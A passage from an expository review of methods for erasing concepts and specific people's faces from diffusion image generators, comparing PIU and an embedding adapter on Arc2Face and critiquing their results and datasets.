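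They conclude that most methods steer the model away from a concept instead of removing it. ESD and UCE fit this description well. Gradient ascent looks more like removal, because it resisted the probes and because stronger erasure led it towards one consistent substitute, while ESD drew many different things. STEREO is in between, since its concepts often returned when the original model ran the first ten denoising steps.

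The three methods that resisted learned embeddings best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Erasing a celebrity would probably damage the model's images of people with similar faces. The completion probe might also give different results for identities, because an identity may not be settled after five steps.

### Generators that take a face embedding

Arc2Face, a portrait generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, doesn't use a name that a developer could disconnect from a face. It turns a photograph into an ArcFace embedding of 512 numbers, adds zeros to reach the 768 that its text encoder expects, and substitutes the result for one word in a fixed prompt, roughly "photo of a [face] person". The input supplies the likeness by design, and the same procedure works for anyone with a photograph. Each photograph of a person gives a slightly different embedding, so to erase that person,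 a developer has to change what the model draws for a whole region of embeddings.

PIU, the method of Cancino Estrada and colleagues, fine-tunes the generator to draw another person's face in that region. It adapts ESD's training target by putting a replacement person, the anchor, where ESD has the empty prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)\bigr]$$

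Here $c_f$ and $c_a$ are the conditions for the person to forget and the anchor, and $\theta^*$ are the original weights. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.5 for the erased person and 0.35 for the anchor. With $\eta=0$ the target is 0.35, the anchor's own value. With $\eta=1$ it is $0.35-0.15=0.20$, which also pushes the model away from the erased person. A second loss keeps the predictions for other people close to the original model's.

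Training uses the erased person's embeddings and random mixtures of them, so that the edit covers the space between known photographs. It changes only the cross-attention layers that distinguish identities most clearly, which hold 4.29% of the model's parameters. In a test on ten people, fine-tuning the whole network erased them more strongly, but retained people's similarity to their own photographs fell to 0.294, compared with 0.709 when training changed only the selected layers.

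The main test erased 50 people, each from a fresh copy of Arc2Face. ArcFace similarity to the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while retained people's similarity to their own photographs fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. An earlier method, WID, erased people almost as well (0.32), but it has no term to protect others, and the figure for retained people fell to 0.44. With UCE, the retained figure was 0.70, but the erasure was much weaker. The retained people came from the rest of the dataset, so most of them probably looked little like the person erased, and the results provide little evidence about the effect on lookalikes.

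### Choosing the replacement face

If the anchor looks almost the same as the erased person, the bracket in the formula is close to zero, so training changes little. Cancino Estrada and colleagues expect an anchor that is too different to distort the model's faces. In a test with 20 people, similarity after erasure was 0.289 with anchors that had a similarity of about 0.1 to the erased person, 0.392 with anchors at 0.2, and 0.463 with anchors at 0.3. The researchers chose 0.2 as a compromise between erasure and image quality. Retained similarity for other people barely changed, from 0.716 with anchors at 0.3 to 0.712 with anchors at 0.1, although the researchers argue that distant anchors harm the model's images of other people.

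Tok studied this choice with a simpler method that leaves the generator unchanged. An adapter alters each embedding $x$ before it reaches Arc2Face:

$$A(x)=\mathrm{normalise}(x+UDx)$$

$D$ reduces the 512 numbers to 8 and $U$ expands them back to 512, so the adapter has only 8,192 parameters. Training moves the erased person's embeddings towards those of a replacement and keeps everyone else's close to their original values. Tok first tried to reproduce PIU, before official code was available, but could not find a setting that both erased the target and preserved other people well.

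The test deliberately used difficult cases. From 5,956 people in a dataset of celebrity photographs called CelebA, Tok selected the 30 whose three nearest neighbours were most similar to them. Each neighbour was a possible replacement. The table shows four ways of choosing among them, with a match counted only if the person was the nearest in a small gallery and passed a similarity cutoff:

| Replacement | Similarity to the erased person | Faces that still match the erased person | Faces that reach the replacement | The replacement's own portraits that match |
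|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.87 | 51.9% | 48.0% | 53.9% |
| Random | 0.55 | 25.8% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 2.6% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% |

Using the most similar face as the replacement eliminated all matches for only 9 of the 30 people, while using the least similar face did so for all 30. Tok concludes that the nearest face is the wrong target, because the edit can reach it and still produce a face that software recognises as the erased person.

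The data may exaggerate this effect, because some of the "nearest neighbours" may be the erased person listed again under another identity. On average, the nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.87, while the other two have only 0.34 and 0.29. In CelebA-HQ, a related set of photographs, Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that similarities above 0.6 almost always meant the same person, though Tok compared averages of several photographs, which tend to be more alike than single pictures. In the first row of the table, nearly all the faces matched one of the two identities, in almost equal shares, as they would if both identities were the same person. Tok reports no check for such duplicates. If there are many, the experiment mostly shows that erasure fails when the replacement is the same person.

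PIU's results support the broader point that a less similar replacement erases more. They also suggest that the two studies disagree less than it seems. Tok criticises earlier work for choosing nearby anchors, but PIU's preferred similarity of 0.2 is below the average for each of Tok's four options.

In Tok's test, people who resemble the erased person matched their own portraits about 80% of the time, compared with 98% for randomly chosen people. The choice of replacement made almost no difference. The nearest neighbour seems to account for most of the gap. The average of 53.9%, 92.2% and 94.3% is 80.1%, almost exactly the figure for all three neighbours in every setting. So the nearest neighbour's portraits probably match only about 54% of the time whichever replacement Tok chooses, and redirecting a face to somebody doesn't appear to make that person harder to draw. Tok gives no figures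 for Arc2Face without the adapter, so the software may have confused these people before any edit.

A more serious problem is that the replacement is a real person. In the most successful setting, 710 of 720 attempts to draw the erased people produced the replacement's face, so anyone trying to misuse an erased person's likeness would get the replacement's instead. Tok recommends using a synthetic face or the face of someone who has agreed to the role.

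Neither study tested an attack on the erasure. Removing Tok's adapter restores the original generator, and an attacker may be able to recover the face even with the adapter in place. Apart from the final rescaling, the adapter multiplies each embedding by the matrix $I+UD$. If that matrix has an inverse, some other input produces the erased person's original embedding, and Arc2Face will draw the same face. PIU changes the generator's weights, so nobody can simply remove it, but its results don't show whether an embedding outside the trained region could restore the face.
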